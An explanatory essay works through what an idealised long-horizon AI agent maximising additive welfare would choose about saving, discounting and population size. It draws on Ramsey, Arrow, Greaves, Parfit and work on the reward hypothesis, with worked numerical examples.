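# Adding up utility over the whole predicted future: what a long-horizon AI would do about population, resources and people

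## What is an agent that adds up utility over the whole predicted future?

In decision theory and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses between courses of action, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Its utility function gives each possible future a score, which is higher the more the agent prefers that future. An agent that adds up utility over the whole predicted future is an idealised decision-maker. It predicts what each available plan would lead to, scores the resulting future by adding up how well people fare in it, across everyone and all time, and carries out the plan with the highest expected score.

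This agent combines ideas from different fields. The classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick judged acts by the total happiness they produce. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the standard account of choice between risky prospects. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards, the program's aim is usually to collect the largest total reward over time. The resulting agent is simple enough that its behavior can be worked out with pencil and paper, though how closely real AI systems resemble it is a separate empirical question.

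The agent is also long-horizon, which here means that it gives distant outcomes nearly as much weight as near ones. The term describes what the agent cares about, not its ability to work on long tasks. A program might work for a month on a piece of software and be indifferent to everything that happens after delivery.

### Predicting, scoring, averaging

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2015) describes a standard version of such an agent. At each time step, the agent acts and receives an observation, and the record of all actions and observations so far is called a history. The agent's model of its environment assigns a probability to each observation that might follow an action. Hibbard compares the agent's calculation to a giant game of chess in which the agent and the environment take turns. The agent works through the tree of possible continuations,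 averaging over the moves the environment might make and choosing the best of its own.

Call everything the agent predicts will happen after it carries out a plan, to the end of its horizon, a complete future. Since the world is uncertain, one plan can lead to many complete futures. The agent scores each of them with its utility function U and takes the average, giving likelier futures more weight:

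**Value of a plan = Σ over futures [ probability of the future, given the plan × U(future) ]**

This average is the plan's expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has utility 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the utilities were instead 2 for getting wet, 4 for carrying the umbrella and 8 for staying dry without it, their order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella at home would have expected utility 4.4 and taking it 4, so the walker should leave it. The sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore matter, as well as their order. Adding the same number to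 every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes a choice, so where zero falls on the scale is arbitrary.

Nothing so far settles what U measures. In the agent that concerns us U comes from welfare, meaning how good a life, or a period of it, is for the one who lives it:

**U(future) = Σ over periods t [ βᵗ × sum of the welfare of everyone alive in period t ]**

The discount factor β is the weight of each period relative to the one before it. At β = 1, all periods count equally. A score that sums separate scores for each person and each period is called an additive utility.

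Two plans show how it works. Plan A gives ten people a welfare of 5 in each of two periods. Plan B gives ten people a welfare of 2 in the first period and twenty people a welfare of 5 in the second. The example uses β = 1 and, for now, treats both forecasts as certain.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Sum of welfare | Average per person and period | Average welfare in the worst period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
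| Plan A | 10 people at 5 | 10 people at 5 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Plan B | 10 people at 2 | 20 people at 5 | 120 | 4 | 2 |

The additive agent picks Plan B because its total is 120, compared with 100 for Plan A. An agent that scores futures by the average per person and period picks Plan A, as does one that looks only at the worst period. All three agents have the same forecasts and the same facts about welfare, so the difference in their choices comes entirely from the form of U.

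The agent treats uncertainty as it did in the umbrella example. Suppose Plan B may fail, in which case the second period again has ten people with a welfare of 2 and the total is 40. If the probability of success is p, Plan B has an expected utility of 120p + 40(1 − p), or 40 + 80p. The additive agent prefers it to the safe 100 of Plan A whenever p is above 0.75. At p = 0.8, Plan B's expected utility is 104, so the agent chooses it despite a one-in-five chance of a total of only 40.

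### Adding over chances, over times and over people

That small calculation involves three kinds of addition. The agent adds over chances when it weights Plan B's success and failure by their probabilities, over times when it combines the two periods into one total, and over people when it counts twenty people at 5 as 100. Writers on AI often call all of this "utilitarian" without distinguishing the three. Each needs its own justification, and the best-known theorem in the field supports only the addition over chances.

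The theorem is von Neumann and Morgenstern's. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. There are four conditions on the preferences, which Hibbard gives in roughly this form:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as K, and M at least as good as L, then M is at least as good as K.
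- Continuity: if L lies between K and M, some mixture of K and M is exactly as good as L.
- Independence: if M is better than L, it stays better when one mixes the same chance of some third lottery K into both.

An agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion article on rivals to expected utility explains two ways to read this. One may take utilities as basic and derive from them what to prefer, or take preferences as basic and derive the utilities. On the second reading, the utility function is a compact description of the agent's choices and need not measure anything that exists apart from them, such as happiness.

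When the outcomes are complete futures, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives one number for each future. It does not restrict how that number depends on what happens inside the future. The agent that scores by averages and the agent that scores by the worst period can both satisfy all four of the theorem's conditions, provided each maximises the expectation of its own score.

Hibbard introduces adding over time as a separate step, using the example of a company. The company maximises the present value of its profits over all future years, discounting later profits because money earns interest. Hibbard then generalises from profit to utility. Adding profits makes sense because dollars from different years are interchangeable after allowing for interest. Whether good and bad periods of history are interchangeable in the same way is a substantive question.

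In reinforcement learning, an agent's preferences must meet certain conditions before they can be expressed as a sum of rewards over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and finds that they guarantee only a score for whole histories, which an agent might need a complete memory of its past to compute. A reward that depends only on the latest experience (a "Markov" reward) requires a fifth condition, Temporal Discount Indifference, which *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts to the case of a single fixed discount factor. Roughly, the condition is that putting the same first step before two different continuations only shrinks the difference in value between them by a set factor. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) reach a similar result by a different route in *Utility Theory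 for Sequential Decision Making*. They find that memoryless preferences give a reward for each step and a multiplier on everything that comes later, and that a plain running total needs a stronger condition. According to *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), three papers have proved results of this type, each adding slightly different conditions to the original four.

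The agent that judges a future by its worst period shows what the extra condition excludes. If average welfare in the first period is 2, this agent is indifferent between 5 and 10 in the second, because the worst period is at 2 either way. If the first period is at 10, it prefers 10 to 5 in the second. Its preferences about the second period therefore depend on the first. This may seem odd, or one may think that a past catastrophe does affect the value of what follows, but it is not inconsistent. As long as the agent remembers the first period, it need not go back on its own plans. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows that the standard model of reinforcement learning is more restrictive than von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, even when combined with the demand that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions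 match tomorrow's. Its main result matters to anyone who adds over people and over times at once: if the people or goals in the total discount the future at different rates, no single reward without memory can represent the combination. The formula for additive utility avoids this problem by using the same β for everybody.

Adding over people has the least support from the theorem. If utility only describes one individual's preferences, then Alice's 10 and Bob's 10 are on separate scales, and the Stanford Encyclopedia likens equating them to equating an A in differential equations with an A in basket weaving. Adding up welfare requires a common scale and assumes that a gain to one person can make up for an equal loss to another. A rational agent's neutrality between possible futures doesn't commit it to neutrality between people, because only one possible future comes about, while the people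 in a future live in it together. U already accounts for all of those people, including any inequality between them that the agent minds, before the agent averages over chances. The arguments for adding over people that start from expected utility all use a further premise about how the good of a group depends on the good of its members.

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, misses this distinction when she argues that reinforcement learning brings with it a crude hedonistic utilitarianism, the doctrine that each act should produce as much pleasure as possible. The two are alike in that both choose acts by a future total. But a chess program that learns from wins adds up reward over time and across possible outcomes, not across people, and its total doesn't include anyone's pleasure. Roff acknowledges that the design of the reward function determines which values such a program promotes,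 which seems to me to answer most of her argument.

### Why the additive form carries the predictions

Knowing that a very capable AI maximises expected utility is not enough to predict what it would do. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Rohin Shah, 2018) shows why. It responds to a view based on "coherence arguments", which are arguments that an agent whose choices do not fit any utility function will end up with a strategy that some other strategy beats for certain. A superintelligent agent would presumably avoid such losses, so, on this view, it must be an expected-utility maximiser, with all the dangers that people associate with single-minded pursuit of a goal.

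Shah replies by constructing, for any policy, a utility function that the policy maximises. A policy is a rule that fixes an action a for each history h. The function U(h, a) equals 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy gets the highest possible score, 1, at every step, so it maximises utility. This works for a robot that only twitches, and for an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with the letter A. Neither has a goal in any ordinary sense, and no one can exploit them by clever trades. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that whatever an agent has been seen to do, some utility function ranks that history above every other. So if outcomes are complete histories, saying that an agent maximises expected utility doesn't rule out any behaviour.

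Shah's critics mostly accept the construction but dispute its importance. A 2019 reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls the argument technically sound but objects that it overlooks a real connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts in 2021, grants that an agent may care about whole histories rather than adding up successes at each moment, but holds that coherence still exerts some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. Shah himself expects that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually behave as if it had goals, because a function that someone has written down must be fairly simple. He thinks people are likely to build such agents, but argues that this depends on the builders and does not follow from any theorem.

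For our purposes, the critics and Shah can both be right. Predictions come from the form of the utility function, and the additive form is very narrow: the welfare numbers and β determine the utility function completely. An additive agent that knows the two plans above must choose Plan B, unless it discounts so steeply that β is below 0.6. If we saw it choose Plan A without such steep discounting, we would have to give up the hypothesis that it is additive. Shah's all-purpose utility function could be made to fit either choice after the fact.

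### The zero level and a stock of resources

As the umbrella example showed, expected utility has no natural zero. A sum of welfare over people needs one when the plans being compared contain different numbers of people. If we subtract 3 from every welfare figure in the two plans, Plan A has ten people at 2 in both periods, for a total of 40, and Plan B has ten people at −1 and then twenty at 2, for a total of 30. This reverses the agent's choice, because the subtraction takes 3 points from each person in each period and Plan B has more people in the second period. The zero therefore needs a meaning, and it usually stands for a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding for the person who lives it. Where that point lies in human experience is a hard question of ethics and psychology that mathematics does not help answer.

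A small model makes it possible to compare different choices in numbers. There is a stock of resources R, which N people share equally, so that each receives c = R/N. Each person's welfare is

**welfare = ln(c / c₀)**

where ln is the natural logarithm and c₀, the zero level, is the amount of resources at which a life is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Someone who receives exactly c₀ has a welfare of ln(1) = 0, and someone who receives less has a negative welfare. With R = 100 and c₀ = 1, the model gives these values:

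| People (N) | Resources each (c) | Welfare each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.61 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

The logarithm gives resources diminishing returns. Every doubling of a person's resources adds the same 0.69 to welfare, whether from 1 to 2 or from 5 to 10, so one extra unit adds far more for someone who has 2 (a gain of 0.41) than for someone who has 10 (0.10). The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who argued in 1738 that extra money is worth less to people the more they already have. In his example, paying 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats or nothing could be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper.

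The same curve implies equal sharing, so the model needs no extra moral premise for it. If two people have 20 units between them, 10 each gives a total welfare of 4.61, while 15 and 5 gives 4.32, so an agent that maximises the sum will divide resources equally among people who are alike. The model assumes that everyone has the same c₀ and the same curve. It also leaves out work, trade and invention, so people use up resources and never add to the stock. With equal shares, total welfare in a single period is N × ln(R / (N × c₀)). Over several periods, the agent must also decide how much of R to use in each.

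## How much would it take from people alive now for the sake of later people?

Suppose the number of people in each period is fixed, so the agent decides only how much they consume and how much they save. Its choice then depends on three numbers. The first is the discount factor β. Economists usually express it as a yearly rate δ, the pure rate of time discount, at which welfare loses weight merely because it comes later (β = e^(−δ), so δ = 0 means β = 1). At δ = 2%, welfare a century from now has about a seventh of the weight of welfare today. The second is the return on saving, r, which turns one unit saved today into 1 + r units next year. The third is η, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When someone's consumption rises by 1%, the welfare added by one more unit falls by about η per cent. The logarithmic curve of the resource model has η = 1, so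 doubling consumption halves the value of an extra unit. At η = 2, doubling consumption cuts it to a quarter.

Consider putting one unit aside for a year. It comes back as 1 + r units. Against that, next year's welfare has δ less weight, and if consumption per head grows at a rate g, the recipients are richer and each unit adds ηg less to their welfare. As long as r is larger than δ + ηg, the agent gains by saving more. Saving more makes consumption grow faster, which raises ηg, and the agent stops when

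**r = δ + ηg**

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, after the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he asked how much of its income a nation should save to maximize total welfare over all time.

### The saving rate

The rule fixes how fast consumption should grow but not where it should start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) closes the gap for the simplest economy, in which output is proportional to capital, so that a stock K yields rK a year. If people save a share s of output, capital grows at the rate sr. By the Ramsey rule, consumption grows at (r − δ)/η. If capital grew more slowly than that, it would run out. If it grew faster, people would consume less at every date than they could afford. The two rates must therefore be equal, which gives

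**s = (1 − δ/r) / η**

With δ = 0 and η = 1.5, the agent saves two thirds of output. With r = 5% and δ = 2%, it saves 40%. The table adds the values of δ and η that William Cline (1992), William Nordhaus (1994) and Nicholas Stern (2007) used in their studies of climate change, though their models are far more complicated. All rows assume a return of 5%. The last column compares each row with a community that consumes all its output every year and therefore never grows.

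| η | δ | Share of output saved | Growth of consumption | Years until consumption passes the no-saving level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 (Cline) | 67% | 3.3% | 33 |
| 1.5 | 2% | 40% | 2.0% | 26 |
| 1 | 3% (Nordhaus) | 40% | 2.0% | 26 |
| 1 | 0.1% (Stern) | 98% | 4.9% | 80 |

In the first row, people at first consume a third of what they produce. After 33 years they are better off than if nobody had saved, and after a century they consume about nine times as much as they otherwise would have. In the last row, most of the people who make the sacrifice die before it pays off.

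When δ = 0, the return r drops out of the formula. A higher return makes each saved unit more productive, but it also makes later people richer, and the two effects on the share saved cancel. Ramsey called the result paradoxical.

Plans are hard to compare when δ = 0 and the future is endless, because the sums of welfare may be infinite. Ramsey therefore assumed that welfare has a ceiling, which he named Bliss, and minimised the total shortfall from it. When η is above 1, welfare does have a ceiling, and in the growing economy the shortfall shrinks fast enough for its sum to be finite. John Maynard Keynes gave Ramsey a short argument for the resulting saving rule. If a community that saves £z a year saves £1 less, it reaches every later stage 1/z of a year late, and so loses 1/z of the gap between Bliss and its present welfare. Under the best plan, this loss equals the welfare gained by spending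 the pound now. In Ramsey's illustration, a family has £500 a year, Bliss is 8, and living on £200 gives a welfare of 3, with a further pound adding about 1/60. Saving £300 meets the rule, because 300 × 1/60 = 5, which is the gap between 8 and 3. Ramsey conceded that this was far more saving than anyone would normally recommend.

The device fails for the logarithmic curve because that curve has no ceiling. With η = 1 and δ = 0, the formula gives a saving rate of 100%, at which nobody ever consumes anything. It gives this result because every lower rate loses to a higher one. At a return of 5%, a community that saves 95% of output begins with half the consumption of a community that saves 90%. Its consumption catches up after about 277 years and its total welfare is ahead for good after about 555, but a community that saves 96% eventually overtakes it in the same way.

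### A stock that cannot grow

The stock R in the resource model yields no return, so r = 0 and whatever one period uses is lost to all the others. To keep the question of timing apart from the question of which lives are worth living, let welfare in each period be √c, which is never negative. With no discounting, the agent divides the stock equally among the periods, as it does among people, because √c also has diminishing returns. Each of T periods gets R/T, and the sum of welfare is T × √(R/T) = √(RT). With R = 100:

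| Periods (T) | Resources in each period | Present's share of the stock | Sum of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100% | 10 |
| 4 | 25 | 25% | 20 |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

As the horizon lengthens, total utility rises without limit and the present's share of the stock shrinks toward zero. There is a best plan for any finite horizon, however little it gives each period, but there is none for an endless horizon. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes the argument to the mathematician David Gale, who pictured the stock as a cake that never goes stale. Any plan that uses some of the cake must give some periods more than others, and the agent can improve it by evening out two of them. The only even plan gives every period nothing, which is worse than any other plan.

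Comparing running totals instead of full totals doesn't solve the problem either. Under the "overtaking" test, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and Tjalling Koopmans proposed in the 1960s, one plan is at least as good as another if, from some date onwards, its running total is never lower. This test ranks many plans whose full sums are infinite. But if a plan treats two periods unequally, evening them out gives a running total that is higher once both periods have passed and stays higher, so every way of dividing the cake is still worse than some other.

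A discount factor below 1 restores a best plan. The agent now maximises the sum of βᵗ√cₜ. At the best plan, an extra unit must add the same discounted welfare in every period, and since an extra unit adds 1/(2√c), consumption has to fall in proportion to β²ᵗ. Period t (counting the present as 0) receives

**cₜ = R(1 − β²)β²ᵗ**

and the discounted sum is √(R/(1 − β²)), which is finite. With R = 100 and β = 0.9, the present gets 19 units, the next period 15.4 and the tenth after the present 2.3. The first 22 periods use up 99% of the stock. With β = 0.99, the present gets only 2 units, and the same 99% lasts for about 229 periods. As β approaches 1, the present's share again approaches zero.

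The agent so has a workable plan, but only because the plan leaves distant people almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar contrast in models where production needs both machinery and an exhaustible resource. With any positive discount rate (δ > 0), the best plan lets consumption fall to zero in the long run, whereas without discounting (δ = 0) consumption can rise indefinitely. Whether discounting is the kinder choice therefore depends on the economy.

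### Should welfare count for less because it comes later?

Henry Sidgwick held that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness", a line the Encyclopedia quotes from the 1907 edition of *The Methods of Ethics*. He allowed for the greater uncertainty of later effects, including whether anyone will be there to feel them. A yearly risk of extinction reduces the weight of later happiness in an expected sum exactly as a discount rate would. Ramsey more bluntly called discounting later enjoyments for time alone "ethically indefensible" and said it came from a weak imagination.

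*Discounting for climate change*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, surveys the arguments on both sides and reports one against discounting, from the economist Tyler Cowen, that doesn't rest on a bare appeal to impartiality. In Cowen's example, Sarah could live either in this century or in the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next, and the choice makes no difference to anyone else. An agent with δ = 2% would prefer that she live a hundred years earlier unless the later life were more than seven times as good, even though the earlier life would be worse for her and no better for anyone else.

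The case for discounting rests largely on endless horizons. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans recalled his earlier finding that no utility function over all endless consumption paths can be neutral about timing and also satisfy some other reasonable postulates. The economist Peter Diamond published a proof of a closely related result in 1965. He showed that any score for endless futures has to favour some generations over others if it meets two conditions. Small changes in welfare must make only small changes to the score, and a future that is better for one generation and worse for none must score higher.

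Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, illustrates the problem with a simple case. People live on a constant flow of perishable goods and cannot save. Then only the first generation is given the chance to give up some goods in return for a small gain to every later generation forever. Its loss is finite and the undiscounted gains add up to infinity, so any sacrifice is worth making, and a larger one is always better until the generation has given up its entire income.

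Koopmans and Ramsey both avoided this by comparing only paths that approach a good enough state quickly enough, and treating the rest as inferior. Koopmans kept an ethical preference for neutrality between generations even though he had proved the theorem that others use against it. Even someone who accepts the theorem needs very little discounting to satisfy it. Greaves, following the economist Partha Dasgupta, notes that any positive rate is enough, however small, and gives 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent a year as an example. Such a rate would restore a best plan for Gale's cake, but it would not noticeably reduce anyone's burden. Stern's rate of 0.1% is vastly higher, and at η = 1 it still leaves a saving rate of 98%.

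### The demand on the first generations

Kenneth Arrow argues for discounting mainly because people alive now would otherwise have to save too much. He takes 1.5 as the upper end of the available estimates of η and finds that an agent that doesn't discount would save at least two thirds of income. He calls this an "incredible and unacceptable strain" on the present generation and concludes that the pure rate of time discount must be positive, suggesting about 1%.

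At η = 1.5 and a return of 5%, a discount rate of 1% lowers the saving rate only from 67% to 53%. To lower it to 20% by discounting alone, δ would have to be 3.5%, and a person's welfare a century from now would then have about one thirty-third of the weight of welfare today. That discount would apply to every effect on that person, including a poisoned water supply, even if she were poorer than we are. The objection that the poor should not give up so much for the rich is a reason to consider how rich people are, but it does not by itself justify giving welfare less weight because it comes later.

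In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) rejects discounting for time alone. He recognizes that without discounting, maximizing total welfare over a very long future is more likely to require heavy sacrifices from poor generations for the benefit of later ones that are far better off. He objects to balancing one group's losses against another's gains, which he finds even less justifiable between generations than among contemporaries. He asks instead what savings rule people would adopt if they did not know which generation they belonged to, cared about their descendants, and wanted earlier generations to have followed the same rule. He expects them to choose low rates while a society is poor and higher ones as it grows richer. In his view, saving can stop once there is enough to sustain just institutions, which need not require great wealth.

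Under the formula for s, by contrast, the share saved is the same however small the initial stock of capital, and saving never stops. But Rawls gives no numbers for his own schedule, and says the most one can hope for is to exclude certain extremes.

Arrow justifies favoring the present by appealing to people's obligations to themselves, rather than simply declaring later welfare less valuable. He thinks people also have an obligation to treat all generations alike, but need not sacrifice themselves completely to it. Each generation may therefore give its own welfare extra weight while treating all later generations equally. Since no generation controls what its successors will do, saving becomes a game between generations. Arrow cites work by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak suggesting that the outcome resembles the path of a single planner with a constant discount rate, even though no generation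 discounts that way.

Arrow also cites Ramsey for support, since Ramsey once told friends at Cambridge that the eventual cooling of the world had a present value of almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favours the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's reading, that Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate to his friends and, in his 1928 paper, the rate appropriate for public decisions.

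That distinction also matters for Arrow's argument. Critics whom Greaves cites reply that one can think later welfare is just as valuable as present welfare without thinking that anyone must maximise the total. This is a good reply for people, who may have lives of their own to lead. It doesn't apply to the additive agent, which belongs to no generation and does maximise the total, so for that agent β = 1 leads directly to the sacrifice.

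### Richer descendants, or more of them

One can also defend the undiscounted sum by arguing that it requires less saving than Arrow supposes. If later people will be richer, each extra unit of consumption gives them less welfare than it gives us. The figure of two thirds already includes this effect at η = 1.5, so the defender must argue that extra consumption loses value faster, which means a higher η. At η = 2 the undiscounted agent saves half of output, and at η = 4 a quarter. Greaves mentions several economists who argue this way, and others who expect technical progress to reduce the saving needed.

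A thought experiment from the economist Anthony Atkinson, which Greaves describes, partly tests whether η could be so high. We take money from a person with £50,000 and give it to a person with £20,000, but some of it is lost on the way. If the transfer stops being worthwhile once 60% is lost, η is 1. At η = 1.5 the limit is about 75%, and at η = 4 it is about 97%. So anyone who adopts η = 4 to spare people alive now from saving must also approve of taking £100 from the richer person to give the poorer one £3. Greaves also reviews studies of actual behaviour. One study of insurance purchases implies an η between 2 and 4, while British tax policy in the late 1990s implies about 1.3 to 1.4. These may not measure the same thing, since one concerns people's attitudes to risk and the other a government's attitude to inequality.

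All of this assumes that growth makes each person richer. In the Ramsey rule, g is the growth rate of consumption per head. If the economy and the population double together, g is zero, and so is ηg, the term that was limiting saving.

The resource model, with its logarithmic welfare and c₀ = 1, shows the size of the effect. Ten people today have 10 units each. Suppose each gives up one unit, at a total cost in welfare of 1.05, and that the ten units they save grow to 40 by the time of their descendants, who already have 400 units between them. What the 40 units are worth depends on how many descendants there are:

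| Descendants without the extra saving | Use of the 40 saved units | Gain in total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people with 40 units each | 4 more units for each person | 0.95 |
| 40 people with 10 units each | 1 more unit for each person | 3.81 |
| 40 people with 10 units each | 4 additional people with 10 units each | 9.21 |

In the first case the agent leaves the ten units with the people alive now. In the second it takes them, because there are more descendants and each is poorer. Ramsey noted in passing that a growing population is a reason to save even more. The last case goes beyond Ramsey's problem, which took the number of people as given. A new person with 10 units adds a whole life's welfare of 2.30, or 0.23 per unit, whereas a unit given to someone who already has 10 adds about 0.10. The hundredth new person adds as much as the first, so the agent doesn't face diminishing returns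 as it adds people. This assumes that the agent counts the welfare of a new life the same way as a gain to an existing one, as a plain sum does.

Rawls also remarks that the gains to later generations may outweigh almost any present sacrifice, if only because more capital can support a larger population. Koopmans largely avoided this result by counting welfare per head, so that greater numbers gave no generation an advantage. His analysis in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* shows that if population size is given some weight, it is always better to put off the reward for the initial sacrifice a little longer.

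A moderate discount rate does not prevent this. Suppose the return stays at 5%, the discount rate δ is 2%, and savings go into additional people at an unchanged standard of living. Waiting one more year multiplies the number of people the savings can support by 1.05 and the weight of their welfare by about 0.98, so the agent always does better to wait. No plan is therefore best, even though the same discount rate limited saving to 40% of output when the population was fixed. The agent stops postponing only if the return on saving falls to 2%, as it might when land or materials become scarce.

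## How many people would it want to exist?

Once resources stop growing, waiting no longer makes room for more people, and every additional person leaves less for the others. The agent then has to compare a new person's welfare with the welfare everyone else loses by sharing.

### The last person worth adding

Write u(c) for the welfare of someone who receives c units of resources. When N people share a stock R, their total welfare is N × u(R/N). Now add one person. The newcomer has a welfare of about u(c). To supply the newcomer's c units, each of the N others gives up roughly c/N. A unit is worth u′(c) to each of them, where u′(c) is the slope of the welfare curve at c, so together they lose c × u′(c). The agent keeps adding people while the newcomer's welfare is larger than the others' loss, and stops when the two are equal:

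**u(c) = c × u′(c)**

Greaves, in *Optimum population size*, derives the same condition and shows how to find the best share on a graph of welfare against resources. It is the point where a straight line from no resources and no welfare just touches the curve. The slope of a line from that starting point to the curve is welfare per unit of resources, and with a fixed stock, the agent gets the largest total when each unit produces the most welfare.

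In the resource model, u(c) = ln(c/c₀) and the slope is 1/c, so c × u′(c) is always 1. A newcomer therefore lowers the others' total welfare by about 1, whether they are rich or poor, because rich people give up more units but lose less welfare from each. The agent keeps adding people until a newcomer's own welfare falls to 1, which happens when c is e times the zero level, or about 2.72 × c₀. With R = 1,000 and c₀ = 1, the best population is 1,000/e, or about 368.

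| People (N) | Resources each | Welfare each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 4.61 | 46 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.30 | 230 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.61 | 322 |
| 368 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 368 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.69 | 347 |
| 900 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Any population between about 260 and 490 gives at least 95% of the maximum total. The agent is therefore almost indifferent between a population of 260 and one of 490, even though people in the smaller population have nearly twice the welfare.

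If the stock doubles, the best population doubles to 736, because the agent turns all additional wealth into additional people. Nobody gets more than 2.72 times the zero level, however large the stock. Greaves, citing work by Partha Dasgupta from 1969, expects a similar result for welfare curves of the usual shape, with the best share unlikely to be more than a few times the zero level. She notes that this is counterintuitive if we think people in the best world should have many times that amount, but she doubts that we really have that intuition. An agent that scored futures by average welfare would choose a population of one.

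*Logarithms and Total Utilitarianism*, a blog post, works through the same model with R = 100 and gets 37 people. Its author thought the exact proportion depended on using base-10 logarithms, but a reader correctly replied that every base gives R/e. Changing the base multiplies all welfare figures by the same number, so the newcomer's gain and the others' loss still balance at the same population.

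### How the welfare curve decides the number

Another reader of that post distinguished two features of the logarithm that have opposite effects on the number of people the agent would want. Diminishing returns favour more people, because resources add more welfare when the agent spreads them thinly. But the zero level favours fewer, because each person's first c₀ units only bring that life up to zero.

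Without diminishing returns, the best population size depends only on the zero level. Suppose a person's welfare is c − c₀, so that each life requires a fixed amount of resources, c₀, and every unit above that is worth the same. Total welfare is then R − N × c₀. Each extra person lowers it by c₀, so the smallest possible population is best. With R = 1,000 and c₀ = 1, one person gives a total of 999 and 500 people give 500. A comment under the post describes a case of this kind, in which childhood uses up resources and has no value in itself, while every later year is equally good. A few people with extremely long lives would then be best, since each new person requires another childhood.

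If welfare is zero at zero resources and has diminishing returns, no population is large enough to maximize the total. Renström and Spataro give a short general proof in *The Optimum Growth Rate for Population under Critical-Level Utilitarism*, showing that N + 1 people sharing a stock have a larger total than N people sharing it. Adding another person therefore always raises the total, even as everyone's share shrinks toward nothing. If welfare is √c, the total is √(RN), which grows without limit as people are added. If welfare is ln(1 + c), the total keeps rising toward a ceiling of R but never reaches it.

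Between these extremes, the answer depends on η, the measure of how fast extra consumption loses value. For curves with a constant η and a zero level c₀, the condition u(c) = c × u′(c) gives

**best share = c₀ × η^(1/(η − 1))**

which approaches e × c₀ as η approaches 1. For η = 2, one can check this by hand. Welfare is 1 − c₀/c, the others' loss is c₀/c, and the two are equal when c = 2c₀.

| η | Welfare when c₀ = 1 | Best share | Best population for R = 1,000 |
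|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c − 1 | the whole stock | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2(√c − 1) | 4 | 250 |
| 1 | ln c | 2.72 | 368 |
| 2 | 1 − 1/c | 2 | 500 |
| 4 | (1 − 1/c³)/3 | 1.59 | 630 |

The row for η = 0.5 doubles the square root that led to an unlimited population earlier, then subtracts a constant. The doubling doesn't change the best population. Subtracting the constant makes life worth living only above one unit, which brings the best population down to 250.

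The last row is awkward for people who defend the undiscounted sum of welfare by choosing a high η. At η = 4, the agent asks the present generation to save only a quarter of output, but when it chooses the population size, it gives each person only 1.59 times the zero level.

### Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion

Philosophers usually discuss large populations without mentioning a stock of resources. Their best-known problem, the Repugnant Conclusion, comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry of the same name. Take any population of ten billion or more in which everyone lives extremely well. According to the conclusion, we can imagine a far larger one that would be better, if nothing else differed, although the people in it "have lives that are barely worth living".

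The total view directly implies that a large enough population is better than a smaller one with higher welfare per person, however small the positive welfare of each person in the larger population. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of a trillion. If each person's welfare is only 0.01, any population above a hundred trillion has a larger total, so the total view ranks it as better.

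This is a claim about which populations are better, whether or not anyone could bring them about. Greaves, following the philosopher Michael Huemer, distinguishes this "theoretical" conclusion from a "practical" one. The practical version is that for any feasible state of the world, and any positive level of welfare, however low, there is a better feasible state in which nobody is above that level. Greaves argues that the total view implies the practical version only under quite special and unrealistic assumptions about how welfare depends on population size.

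The resource model illustrates the difference. Ten people with 100 units each have a total welfare of 46. If 951 people share the same stock, each has a welfare of about 0.05, and their total is 48. The agent would choose 951 people over ten if those were the only two options, but it prefers 368 people to either. With 990 people, each has a welfare of 0.01 and the total is only 10, so the agent would prefer the original ten people.

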